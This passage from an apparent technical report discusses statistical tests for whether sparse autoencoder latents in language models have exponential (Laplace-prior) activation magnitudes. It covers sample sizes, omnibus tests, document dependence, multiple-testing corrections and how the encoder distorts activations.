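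For 80% power at the 5% level, the average Z must be 0.84 standard deviations beyond the cut-off of 1.96, or 2.80 in size. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80²/(0.290·(θ − 1)²) ≈ 27/(θ − 1)²

The test thus needs about 2,700 active magnitudes to detect θ = 0.9 and 10,800 to detect θ = 0.95. Halving θ's distance from 1 quadruples the number needed. For a latent that is active on 0.1% of tokens, collecting 10,800 active magnitudes requires running the model on about 10.8 million tokens.

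The formula gives the same requirement for heavier and lighter tails, but K rises faster as θ drops below 1 than it falls as θ increases above 1. With the actual means and standard deviations of K, the requirement is about 2,300 for θ = 0.9 and 3,200 for θ = 1.1. This difference shrinks as θ approaches 1.

K needs less than a third as many magnitudes as the crude test from the first section to detect the same small departure from Laplace when we estimate the mean from the sample. The crude test only counts the magnitudes beyond five times the mean, so it ignores how far each one lies beyond that cut-off and how the rest vary below it.

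All of these numbers depend on the magnitudes being independent, so it is best to sample one token per document. If that leaves too little data, we can use every token and get the interval by resampling whole documents. We repeatedly draw documents at random with replacement, re-estimate θ from each sample, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

### When the sample is very large

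A p-value is almost useless for a frequent latent, because researchers can easily collect millions of tokens, and the test then detects differences too small for anyone interpreting the latent to notice. With a million independent active magnitudes, the test has an 80% chance of rejecting the exponential when θ = 0.995. The distribution with that θ has 0.685% of its values beyond five means, compared with 0.674% for an exponential.

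Desgagné and colleagues faced the same problem with 2,037 refrigerator temperatures. They expected any test to reject any standard distribution at that sample size, so they drew a million random subsamples of 50 temperatures and tested each one. The test rejected the Laplace in 42.5% of the subsamples and the Gaussian in 97.5%. The Laplace clearly fits better than the Gaussian, but these percentages depend on the subsample size, and the test would reject the Laplace more often too if the subsamples were larger.

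For a large sample, it is better to report θ̂ with its interval and what they imply for the tail. An estimate of 0.99 with an interval from 0.986 to 0.994 is significantly different from 1, but it implies only about 3% more values above five times the mean than an exponential distribution has. At θ = 0.9 there are 38% more, and at θ = 0.5 there are about four times as many.

We can also decide in advance which shapes are close enough to Laplace for our purpose. For example, we might accept any θ between 0.95 and 1.05, which keeps the share of activations above five times the mean between about 0.57% and 0.79%. If the whole interval for a latent lies inside this range, the data support calling its activations approximately exponential. If the whole interval lies outside, the departure is large enough to matter. If the interval crosses a boundary, we need more data.

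This rule requires more than a nonsignificant test result. A latent with 100 active magnitudes and θ̂ = 1 would give a nonsignificant result, but its interval would run from about 0.64 to 1.36. If a latent's active magnitudes are exponential, about 14,500 independent ones give an 80% chance that the interval fits between 0.95 and 1.05.

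## Testing for other departures, and across thousands of latents

The tail statistic K compares the exponential with other members of the exponential power family, so it can miss distributions outside that family, such as the log-normal, in which the logarithms of the magnitudes are Gaussian. If those logarithms have standard deviation w, K is w²/2 in large samples. At w = 0.92 this is 0.423, the same value as for an exponential.

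This log-normal has fewer very small values than an exponential and more very large ones. Only 2.1% of its magnitudes are below a tenth of the mean, compared with 9.5% for the exponential, while 1.4% exceed five times the mean and 0.15% exceed ten times the mean, compared with 0.67% and 0.0045%. Having fewer small values lowers K by the same amount that having more large values raises it.

Collecting more data does not help, because the test statistic Z averages about zero at every large sample size. Its standard deviation is about 1.9, so the test rejects the exponential only about 30% of the time, and those rejections split roughly evenly between "heavier" and "lighter". The estimate of θ also settles at 1, because the slope of the likelihood averages zero there. A narrow interval around θ = 1 therefore supports an exponential only if another test has ruled out shapes like this one.

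### Three omnibus tests

An omnibus test checks for departures of any shape. We sort the n rescaled magnitudes from smallest to largest, z₁ to zₙ, and compute uᵢ = 1 − exp(−zᵢ), the share of an exponential distribution that lies below zᵢ. If the magnitudes are exponential, the uᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The Anderson-Darling test adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected shares, giving more weight to both tails. For an exponential, its statistic is

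A² = −n − (1/n)·Σ [(2i − 1)·log uᵢ − (2n − 2i + 1)·zᵢ]

Watson's test weights all parts of the distribution equally and removes any overall shift in the uᵢ, whose average is ū:

U² = 1/(12n) + Σ (uᵢ − (2i − 1)/(2n))² − n·(ū − 1/2)²

Brain and Shapiro designed their 1983 test specifically for the exponential. It uses the gaps between neighbouring magnitudes. When n − i + 1 exponential values are still above a given point, the next one is on average 1/(n − i + 1) of the mean away. The rescaled gaps

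gᵢ = (n − i + 1)·(zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁), with z₀ = 0

therefore all have the same average. Let vᵢ be the sum of the first i rescaled gaps divided by n, for i from 1 to n − 1, and let v̄ be the average of the vᵢ. The statistic is

BS = 12(n − 1)·(v̄ − 1/2)² + [5(n − 1)/((n + 2)(n − 2))]·(n − 2 + 6n·v̄ − 12·Σ i·vᵢ/(n − 1))²

The first term, with v̄ − 1/2, is large if the rescaled gaps steadily grow, as they do for a heavy tail, or steadily shrink. The second is large if the gaps in the middle differ from those at both ends. The log-normal with w = 0.92 has large gaps at both ends, so with 200 magnitudes the second term averages about 30, while the first averages less than 2. A sum of the two terms above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would almost always reject. A² would average more than 3, well above its critical value of about 1.32.

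For the ten magnitudes in the previous section's example, A² is 0.32, U² is 0.035 and BS is 2.2. None is close to significant. The critical value for U², for example, is about 0.16.

### Critical values after estimating the mean

Many textbooks and software packages give critical values for a distribution specified in advance. For the Anderson-Darling test at the 5% level, that value is 2.49. We don't know a latent's true mean, so we divide by the sample mean, which lowers the critical value to about 1.32. With 2.49, the test would reject fewer than 1% of exponential samples instead of 5%, and it would miss many real departures.

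The critical value falls because fitting moves the curve toward the sample. Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, write the difference between the sample and the fitted distribution as the difference between the sample and the true distribution, minus the error in the fit. If a sample contains unusually many large values, the fitted mean is too large, so the error in the fit cancels part of the difference between the sample and the true distribution.

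*Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences* (2008) demonstrates the effect with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest difference between the observed and expected shares. Its simulation drew 10,000 samples of 2,500 Gaussian values and tested each against a Gaussian with the sample's own mean and variance. The p-values should have been uniform but were heavily skewed towards 1. *On Misuses of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for One-Sample Goodness-of-Fit* (Zeimbekakis, Schifano and Yan, 2024) describes estimating the parameters from the tested sample as a frequent mistake, along with using the test on dependent or rounded data.

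Simulating the critical values, as for K, avoids the problem. We can do this for a grid of sample sizes and interpolate for each latent.

### Which test has the most power

Desgagné and colleagues compared 40 Laplace tests using 20 families of alternative distributions: six symmetric with heavier tails than the Laplace, six symmetric with lighter tails, and eight asymmetric. They picked 20 members of each family, ranging from nearly Laplace to very different. For each of these 400 alternatives, they drew 100,000 samples at each of four sizes, from 20 to 200. They computed the critical values from a million Laplace samples.

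The table gives average power at the 5% level for n = 200. DLO_X is the combined test for skewness and tail weight from the previous section, Z_S² + Z_K², and DLO_Z is the tail-weight part alone, Z_K.

| Alternatives | Best test | DLO_X | Brain-Shapiro | Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | DLO_X, 81.8% | 81.8% | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| Symmetric | DLO_Z, 79.6% | 76.8% | 79.5% | 76.9% |
| Symmetric, heavier tails | AP_y, 78.0% | 72.9% | 77.4% | 72.8% |
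| Symmetric, lighter tails | DLO_Z, 84.7% | 80.7% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Asymmetric | LK, 89.6% | 89.4% | 73.5% | 86.6% |

AP_y is based on entropy, and LK on averages of sines and cosines. Across all four sample sizes, Brain-Shapiro was the best test against symmetric heavy tails, averaging 0.7 percentage points behind the winner. The entropy test A_ent did best against symmetric light tails, averaging 0.2 points behind. DLO_X was the best all-round test and was never more than 3 points behind.

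Desgagné and colleagues also invented DLO_X and DLO_Z. They note that papers introducing a new test usually recommend it, and they chose a wide range of alternatives to reduce this bias. Still, the overall ranking depends on the mix of alternatives. Eight of the 20 families are asymmetric, which favors tests that measure skewness.

The results for symmetric alternatives are the most relevant to a latent's active magnitudes. If a distribution is symmetric around a known centre, the distances from the centre contain all the information about its shape, and these distances are one-sided like the magnitudes. The Brain-Shapiro version in this comparison already uses distances from the median. The results for asymmetric alternatives don't carry over, because the exponential is itself an asymmetric alternative to the Laplace. The log-normal is too, so the comparison doesn't show how well these tests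 distinguish log-normal magnitudes from exponential ones.

The rankings also changed with sample size. The entropy test AP_v was the best overall at n = 50, with 63.7%, but tenth at n = 200. With samples of 10,000 magnitudes, nearly all of these tests would detect most of the 400 alternatives, so a useful comparison would need distributions much closer to the Laplace.

A comparison designed for one-sided data fills part of this gap. Allison, Santana and colleagues (2017), in *An ‘apples to apples’ comparison of various tests for exponentiality*, compared 20 tests on samples of 10 to 100 values. A test by Baringhaus and Henze had the best overall power. It relies on the fact that the average of e^(−tz) is 1/(1 + t) for an exponential with mean 1. The best test without a tuning parameter was the Cox-Oakes test, whose statistic is

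CO = n + Σ (1 − zᵢ)·log zᵢ

If the data are exponential, CO multiplied by √(6/n)/π is approximately standard normal. CO is the slope of the Weibull likelihood at the point where the Weibull reduces to an exponential, just as K comes from the slope of the exponential power likelihood. Mian and Paul (2017) compared six score and likelihood-ratio tests in *Tests of exponentiality against some parametric over/under-dispersed life time models*, and also found that those based on the Weibull performed best overall.

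Like the test based on K, the Cox-Oakes test misses some log-normals, but at a slightly different value of w. It cannot distinguish an exponential from a log-normal with w = 1, where K is 0.5 and a test based on it would usually detect the difference with 1,000 magnitudes. At w = 0.96, between the values where each test fails, both are weak at that sample size, so using them together does not replace an omnibus test.

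Allison and colleagues also found that the Gini test, which is equivalent to the v̄ term of Brain-Shapiro, had relatively low power in large samples against distributions with a non-monotone hazard. The hazard is the density at x divided by the share of values above x. It is constant for an exponential, but rises and then falls for a log-normal. The other term of Brain-Shapiro therefore matters for detecting distributions like the log-normal.

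Computing time also limits the choice of test when there are thousands of latents. The Baringhaus-Henze statistic adds up a term for every pair of magnitudes, so a latent with 10,000 magnitudes needs 100 million terms. Allison and colleagues needed 25 seconds to compute the test's p-value for a dataset of 43 leukaemia survival times, including choosing the tuning parameter, compared with 0.6 seconds for Cox-Oakes. K and Brain-Shapiro are a practical pair because they need only a sort and a few sums.

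We should choose the tests before looking at the results. On the leukaemia data, two of the 20 tests rejected the exponential at the 5% level (p = 0.038 and 0.040) and 18 did not, so someone who tried all 20 could have reported either conclusion.

### Comparing fitted distributions

Rejecting the exponential does not tell us what the distribution is. To find out, we can fit several candidates and compare how well they predict new data. For active magnitudes, reasonable candidates are:

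- **Exponential power:** changes the tail through θ, and includes the exponential at θ = 1.
- **Weibull:** has a tail of the form exp(−(x/s)^k), and includes the exponential at k = 1.
- **Gamma:** multiplies an exponential density by a power of x, which mainly changes the number of small values.
- **Log-normal:** has few values near zero and a heavy tail.
- **Mixture of exponentials:** describes a latent with weak responses to some inputs and strong responses to others.

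Held-out likelihood is the simplest fair comparison. We fit each distribution to half of the documents and compute the average log density of the magnitudes in the other half. An extra parameter improves the fit to the first half or leaves it unchanged, but it improves the held-out score only if it captures a pattern that both halves share.

When magnitudes follow the log-normal with w = 0.92, the correct distribution scores 0.088 higher per magnitude than an exponential, compared with 0.099 higher when they follow an exponential power distribution with θ = 0.5. The log-normal is therefore almost as far from an exponential as the θ = 0.5 distribution, even though K cannot detect the difference.

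Vuong's test turns such a comparison into a significance test. For each magnitude, we compute d, the log density under one fitted distribution minus the log density under the other. The statistic is

√n · (mean of d) / (standard deviation of d)

A value above 1.96 favours the first distribution and one below −1.96 favours the second. A value near zero means the test cannot distinguish the two, and both could be wrong. In the log-normal example, d has a standard deviation of 0.37, so about 140 magnitudes give an 80% chance of preferring the log-normal to the exponential.

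Vuong's test in this form does not apply to nested distributions, where one is a special case of the other. To test an exponential against a Weibull or gamma, we can use an ordinary likelihood-ratio test. The usual critical value of 3.84 is not valid for testing an exponential against a mixture of two exponentials, because the second mean has no effect when its component has zero weight. We can compare held-out likelihoods in both cases.

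Mixing exponentials with different means always raises K above 0.423, which follows from the pooling formula given earlier. If K is clearly below that value, we can rule out every such mixture without fitting one.

In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin fitted uniform, Gaussian, exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions to the features of three convolutional networks on four image datasets. After the first layer, the uniform and Gaussian fitted very poorly, while the gamma and Weibull fitted significantly better than the exponential. These features came from the networks themselves, not from SAEs, so the result suggests which distributions to try on SAE latents but does not show which would fit them best.

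Their claim that tails get longer with depth is harder to interpret because it relies on a parameter they call θ, which they fitted to the top 1% of values. Their Weibull formula multiplies x by this θ, so doubling every feature value would halve θ without changing the shape of the tail, which depends on the exponent k. Either k or this report's θ would be better for comparing latents, because neither depends on the units.

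### Quantile plots

A quantile plot shows where a distribution departs from an exponential. We plot each sorted magnitude zᵢ against −log(1 − (i − 0.5)/n), which is roughly its expected value under an exponential. If the magnitudes are exponential, the points lie close to a straight line with slope 1. The points bend upwards at the right if the tail is heavier than exponential, and downwards if it is lighter.

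The table gives points on the plot for the log-normal with w = 0.92, in units of the mean.

| Share of magnitudes below | Exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 5.56 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 11.2 |

The points start above the line, drop below it in the middle and end far above it. K averages over these differences, but they are easy to see on the plot.

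The right end of the plot is noisy. The largest of 1,000 exponential magnitudes averages 7.5 times the mean, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so a single high point is weak evidence of a departure. Neighbouring points also move together, because each sorted value must be at least as large as the one before, so a run of points above the line is weaker evidence than it looks. We can judge the noise by drawing the same plot for 20 simulated exponential samples of the same size.

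### Tokens from the same document

All these tests assume that the magnitudes are independent, but tokens in the same document share a topic and a style. Lubana and colleagues found strong dependence between a language model's vectors at different positions, and the latents probably have some of the same dependence.

Dependence reduces the effective sample size. Suppose each document has 10 active magnitudes, and their contributions to K have a correlation of 0.2 within a document. The variance of K is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent magnitudes, so 1,000 magnitudes are equivalent to about 360 independent ones. Without a correction for this, a test would reject a true exponential 24% of the time instead of 5%.

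Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), in *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations*, showed that this can happen even when the values themselves are uncorrelated. They simulated 350 series of 2,500 values in which only the typical size of the values persisted over time, as it does in stock returns. Testing each series against its true distribution with the standard critical values gave p-values that were much too small. A latent could behave similarly if its activations are generally strong in some documents and weak in others.

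Taking one random token from each document removes the dependence, but rare latents then require many documents. If a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, collecting 10,000 active magnitudes takes about 10 million documents. Picking one active token from every document that has any requires far fewer, but it gives a document with 50 active tokens the same weight as a document with one, so the result describes a typical document instead of a typical activation.

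Resampling whole documents, as in the previous section, keeps all the data. We then use the standard deviation of K across the resamples as its standard error, instead of 0.538/√n. For Vuong's test, we can add up d within each document and estimate the variance from the document totals.

An omnibus test needs an extra correction, because resampled data come from the observed distribution, which may not be exponential. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, let F(x) be the observed share of magnitudes below x, and E(x) the share below x under the fitted exponential. Let F\*(x) and E\*(x) be the same shares after resampling and refitting. The resampled statistic is the largest absolute value of

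√n·[(F\*(x) − E\*(x)) − (F(x) − E(x))]

Without the term F(x) − E(x), the resampled statistics would include the latent's real departure from an exponential, and the test would treat that departure as noise.

Chandy and colleagues studied this correction for a single time series, resampling blocks of neighbouring values. They measured dependence with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between each value and the next. The correction worked for moderate dependence but not for very strong dependence. With 400 values, a test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis about 5% of the time at τ = 0.25, 6% at τ = 0.5 and 14% at τ = 0.75.

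They also tested four years of daily S&P 500 returns against a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Two methods that ignored the dependence gave p-values of 0.014 and 0.022, while the block method gave 0.061. For SAEs, whole documents are better resampling units than blocks, because block resampling assumes that the series has the same statistical properties throughout, but language model vectors vary systematically with position.

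### Thousands of latents

If an SAE has 16,384 latents and all of them are exactly exponential, testing each at the 5% level will reject about 819. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which makes even one false rejection unlikely. For K, this raises the critical value of |Z| from 1.96 to about 4.67, so the test misses many moderate departures.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of rejections that are false. We sort the M p-values, find the largest j for which the jth smallest is at most 0.05·j/M, and reject the null hypothesis for the j latents with the smallest p-values. Suppose five latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so we reject three. We would reject one with the Bonferroni correction and four with no correction.

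This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Latents measured on the same tokens may depend on each other in more complicated ways. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any dependence. It divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 latents.

The number of simulations matters here too. With 100,000 simulated samples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. This is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000003 for 16,384 latents, so Bonferroni could not reject for any latent. Benjamini-Hochberg can still reject if at least four latents reach the smallest p-value.

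Even after these corrections, the number of rejections depends on how many tokens we collected, so the distribution of θ̂ across latents is a more informative summary. We can report its median and 10th and 90th percentiles, and plot θ̂ against activation rate to check whether rare latents differ from common ones.

Part of the spread in θ̂ is sampling noise. With 1,000 independent magnitudes per latent, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.059 even if every latent's magnitudes were exactly exponential. To estimate the variance of the true shapes, we subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. For example, if the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimated standard deviation of the true shapes is √(0.15² − 0.059²) ≈ 0.14.

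Because θ̂ can equal 1 for a log-normal, we also need to report how much the best alternative improves the held-out score. This measure does not grow with the sample size either. For an exponential power distribution with θ = 0.95 or 1.05, the improvement over an exponential is only about 0.0004 per magnitude, so 0.0004 is a natural cut-off to use with the range of 0.95 to 1.05 suggested earlier. For the log-normal with w = 0.92, the improvement is more than 200 times this cut-off.

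### From results to a verdict

The table combines these measures for one latent. "Gain" is how much the best alternative improves the held-out score per magnitude over the exponential. All intervals and tests should allow for dependence within documents.

| 95% interval for θ | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inside 0.95 to 1.05 | Omnibus test does not reject, gain below 0.0004 | Approximately exponential, consistent with a Laplace shape |
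| Inside 0.95 to 1.05 | Omnibus test rejects, gain below 0.0004 | Detectably different, but still approximately exponential |
| Inside 0.95 to 1.05 | Omnibus test rejects, gain well above 0.0004 | Not Laplace; check for a log-normal |
| Entirely below 0.95 | Quantile plot bends upwards, exponential power or Weibull predicts best | Heavier tail than Laplace |
| Entirely below 0.95 | Mixture of exponentials predicts best | Possibly several exponential responses combined; read examples from each range |
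| Entirely above 1.05 | Quantile plot bends downwards at the right | Lighter tail than Laplace |
| Entirely above 1.05 | Too many values beyond 5 and 10 times the mean | Few small values but a heavy far tail, as in a Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom |
| Crosses 0.95 or 1.05 | Omnibus test does not reject | Undecided; collect more documents |

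## Allowing for what the encoder does to the activations

The prior describes the coefficients, but the tests in the last two sections use the activations, and the encoder changes the shape of the distribution. Even if every coefficient followed the prior exactly, the activations would not, so an exponential is only an approximate null hypothesis for them.

### Why the estimates do not follow the prior

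In the earlier example, the coefficient equals 0, 1 or 2 with prior probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the instrument reads the true value with probability 0.6 and each of the other two values with probability 0.2.

| Reading | How often | Posterior for 0, 1 and 2 | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.50, 0.43, 0.07 | 0 | 0.57 |
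| 2 | 24% | 0.58, 0.17, 0.25 | 0 | 0.67 |

The average of the three posteriors, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which is the prior. But the MAP estimate is 0 on every token, while the coefficient is 0 on only 70% of them. The posterior mean isn't distributed like the prior either, since it never exceeds 0.67.

In any model, the averaged posterior equals the prior if the data come from that model. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use this fact to check software. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them and compute the posteriors. If the posteriors do not average to the prior, the computation or the code for the model contains an error.

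No such rule holds for MAP estimates, and confusing the two has caused disputes outside machine learning. In *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013), Starck, Donoho and colleagues describe cosmologists who rejected L1 methods for filling gaps in maps of the cosmic microwave background, arguing that L1 assumes a Laplace solution whereas the background is Gaussian according to standard theory. Starck and colleagues reply that this argument wrongly assumes MAP estimates follow the prior, and cite Nikolova's *Model distortions in Bayesian MAP reconstruction* (2007) for the general result that they do not. Even with a correct Gaussian prior, the estimates have less variance than the signal, and only half as much if the signal and the noise have equal variance.

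MAP estimation can also remove zeros. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) gives an example in which Gaussian noise is added to a quantity that equals −1, 0 or 1. If the noise has variance 1 and the prior probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the MAP estimate is never 0. The estimates can therefore contain a higher or lower share of zeros than the coefficients.

### One coefficient and one reading

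If a single coefficient follows a Laplace distribution with scale b and we observe it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, its MAP estimate is the observation soft-thresholded at σ²/b. When σ = b, about 48% of the estimates are exactly zero even though the coefficient itself never is, so zeros alone do not refute the prior.

For only 1% of the estimates to be nonzero, the noise's standard deviation σ has to be about 2.9b, roughly twice the signal's standard deviation of 1.41b. Even the true coefficients would then explain only about a fifth of the variance of the readings, and the estimates would explain about 2%. In this simple case, extreme sparsity together with a good reconstruction does rule out the Laplace prior.

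The nonzero estimates are not exponentially distributed. With σ = b, their density is multiplied by 0.50 over the first distance b above zero, by 0.40 over the second, and by 0.37 over the third, whereas an exponential density is multiplied by 0.37 each time. The estimates therefore include fewer small values than an exponential would, so a coefficient that does follow a Laplace distribution looks slightly light-tailed.

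For the non-negative coefficients of a ReLU SAE, the density of a positive estimate f has a simple form. It is proportional to

e^(−f/b) · Φ(f/σ)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. The first factor is the exponential we are looking for. The second is the distortion, which rises from one half at f = 0 to almost 1 beyond 2σ. The table shows its effect on the tail statistic K, which is 0.423 for an exponential, and on the test statistic Z.

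| Noise | Estimates that are zero | K of the positive estimates | Average Z for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = b/2 | 25% | 0.36 | −3.9 |
| σ = b | 54% | 0.36 | −3.7 |
| σ = 2.9b | 99% | 0.40 | −1.6 |

An undistorted sample with θ = 1.3 would give a K of 0.36. With 1,000 magnitudes and moderate noise, the test would usually reject the exponential even for a coefficient that follows the prior exactly. The distortion is smaller at σ = 2.9b because Φ(f/σ) then changes slowly over the range where most estimates fall.

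One remedy is to raise the cut-off. The distortion almost disappears beyond 2σ, so the excesses over any higher cut-off should still be exponential with mean b. If σ = b, a cut-off at 2b leaves 18% of the positive estimates. As with any high cut-off, this reduces the test's power.

The argument about sparsity does not directly apply to a real SAE. When the dictionary has more columns than the n entries of x, the exact L1 solution generally has at most n nonzero coefficients, even without noise. In the largest SAE of Bricken and colleagues, where n/M is 0.004, exact L1 inference would leave at most 0.4% of the latents active, no matter how well it reconstructed x. To find out what the prior predicts for a particular SAE, we have to run a simulation with that SAE's dictionary and encoder.

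### The simulated null

The simulated null is the distribution of activations that the trained encoder would produce if the prior were true:

1. Choose b and σ. The strict choice estimates σ² from the reconstruction error and sets b = 2σ²/λ.
2. For each simulated token, draw M independent exponential coefficients with mean b.
3. Multiply them by the dictionary D, add the vector c and add Gaussian noise.
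4. Run the trained encoder on the result and record the activations.
5. Apply the same cut-offs and minimum counts as for the real data, and compute K, θ̂ and the omnibus tests for each latent.
6. Compare the distribution of each statistic across latents with its distribution in the real data.

The strict choice of b will often fail immediately, because the scale it implies can be hundreds of times too large, as it was for Anthropic's SAEs. A more generous choice is b = √(V/M), where V is the total variance of the real reconstructions. If the columns have length one, the simulated signal then has the same total variance. We can also shift the simulated vectors to have the same mean as the real ones. The comparison then tests only the shape and independence assumptions.

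Each entry of x is a sum of 16,384 independent terms, one per latent, so x is very close to Gaussian. The length of x, like the L1 norm of the coefficients, hardly varies between tokens. If the variance is spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the standard deviation of the length is at most about 2.6% of its mean. According to *SynthSAEBench*, the vectors at layer 10 of Pythia-160M have a mean length of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, or 18% of the mean. Gaussian vectors centred at zero would vary that much in length only if nearly all their variance lay in about 16 directions.

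The near-Gaussian shape of x also affects what each latent measures. Suppose the 16,384 columns are random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and the encoder scores each latent by projecting x onto its column. Overlaps with the other columns then add interference with a standard deviation of about 2.7b, while the latent's own coefficient has a standard deviation of b. Only an eighth of the score's variance comes from the coefficient the latent is supposed to measure. If we set the threshold so that 60 latents are active on an average token, K is about 0.41. In this rough calculation, an SAE would give nearly exponential magnitudes if the prior were true, but we could learn little from them about the individual coefficients.

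The encoder was not trained on inputs like the simulated ones. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that SAE encoders recover the true coefficients less accurately when features occur in combinations absent from the training data. The strict prior is an extreme case of this, because all 16,384 features occur on every token. A mismatch between real and simulated activations could therefore result from the shape of the coefficients' distribution, their scale, the dependence between them, or the encoder's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

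### A milder null, and false activations

We can isolate the shape of the magnitude distribution by changing only the magnitudes. We take the set of latents active on a real token, replace each activation with a draw from an exponential distribution with that latent's own mean, decode the result, and add the reconstruction error from another token. Running the encoder on this vector shows what it would do to exponential magnitudes among realistic combinations of features. This version can't test how often latents are active, because the set of active latents comes from the SAE.

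Interference is much weaker here, with a standard deviation of about 0.23m if there are 60 active features, random columns in 2,304 dimensions and a common mean magnitude m. But each latent is inactive on most tokens, so even rare large values of interference can produce a large share of its activations. Suppose a latent's feature is present on 0.37% of tokens and its threshold is three standard deviations of the interference. If the interference is roughly Gaussian, it exceeds the threshold on 0.13% of tokens without the feature, while the feature exceeds it on 0.19% of all tokens. About 40% of the latent's activations are then false, and nearly all of these are very small.

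Mixing small false activations with larger true ones raises K to about 0.79, above the value for θ = 0.5, even though the coefficient is exactly exponential whenever the feature is present. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations lowers the share of false activations to about 2% and K to 0.44. The encoder can therefore make an exponential distribution look lighter-tailed or heavier-tailed than it is. If a latent looks heavy-tailed, it helps to check whether it still does at a higher threshold and whether its weakest activations still relate to the feature.

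### Retraining on simulated data

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train a new SAE with the same settings on the simulated vectors. Under the strict prior, this comes close to training on Gaussian noise. The mean and covariance fully describe a Gaussian, and many dictionaries give the same covariance, so the simulated vectors contain almost no information about which dictionary columns we used. Any shape in the new SAE's activations comes from the architecture and the penalty. If real activations have the same shape, that shape is weak evidence about features.

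Retraining is more informative when the simulated features are usually absent, as in the *SynthSAEBench* model. The toolkit generates hundreds of thousands of vectors per second, and training an SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million of them takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. For L1 training, the toolkit can adjust λ automatically to reach a chosen number of active latents, so we can easily match the number in the real SAE. We would need to replace the default feature magnitudes with exponentially distributed ones.

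The new latents may not correspond to the simulated features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 100-dimensional vectors built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, mostly the common ones, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Comparing the distribution of θ̂ across all latents is therefore safer than pairing each latent with a simulated coefficient.

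### The amortisation gap

MAP estimation distorts the activations, and the amortisation gap adds further errors because the encoder may not find the MAP estimate. Suppose two columns have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and x is four times the second column. Projecting x onto the first column gives a score of 2, although its coefficient is zero. A method that fits both coefficients together can assign all of x to the second column, but a one-layer encoder computes each latent's score separately.

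Training can reduce this interference, because encoder weights can differ from the decoder columns, but it can't remove it in general. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* for coefficients with up to K nonzero entries, where K is at least 2 (their K is a count, not the tail statistic). They assume that x has fewer entries than there are coefficients, but enough for sparse methods to recover the coefficients. An encoder made of one matrix and a fixed nonlinearity must fall short of those methods, because all its scores are linear functions of the same n entries of x.

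Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related limit for the posterior mean, assuming coefficients of 0 or 1 and Gaussian noise. If a column partly overlaps with another, no function of a single weighted sum of x gives the posterior mean of that column's coefficient for every x. Evidence for one feature should lower the estimate of a competing feature by an amount that depends on the rest of x.

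O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic 8-dimensional inputs, each generated from 16 coefficients, 3 of them active. They scored each method by the correlation between its estimates and the true coefficients. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than an SAE encoder, and optimising the coefficients separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the others. The true nonzero coefficients were Gaussian, so the experiments did not test how this difference in accuracy would affect an exponential tail.

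To measure that effect on a real SAE, we can keep the dictionary fixed and minimise the L1 loss separately for each token, starting from the encoder's output. A standard choice for this is FISTA, a fast method that repeats gradient steps and soft thresholding. The drop in the loss measures the gap between the encoder's output and the minimum. We then recompute K and θ̂ from the new codes. If a tail that was heavy is now close to exponential, the encoder produced the excess. The new codes are still MAP estimates, so they keep the distortion shown in the one-coefficient calculation.

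The optimisation has to run long enough. O'Neill and colleagues also compared an SAE with sparse coding on GPT-2, using 16,896 latents and 100 optimisation steps per batch. None of the values in the sparse codes was exactly zero, but about 18.6 per token remained after they dropped those below 0.00001. Counting the tiny values as activations would raise K by about 6.8 for a latent with the average activation rate, for the same reason that leaving in the zeros raises it. We can either run the optimisation until the codes contain exact zeros or check that the results do not depend on the cut-off.

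Exact codes can also be unstable. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) show in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that when columns overlap strongly, a small change in x can greatly change the best L1 code. Adding a little noise to x and solving again shows which latents this affects. For those latents, a precise estimate of the tail would be misleading, because their magnitudes depend on details of x that may be noise.

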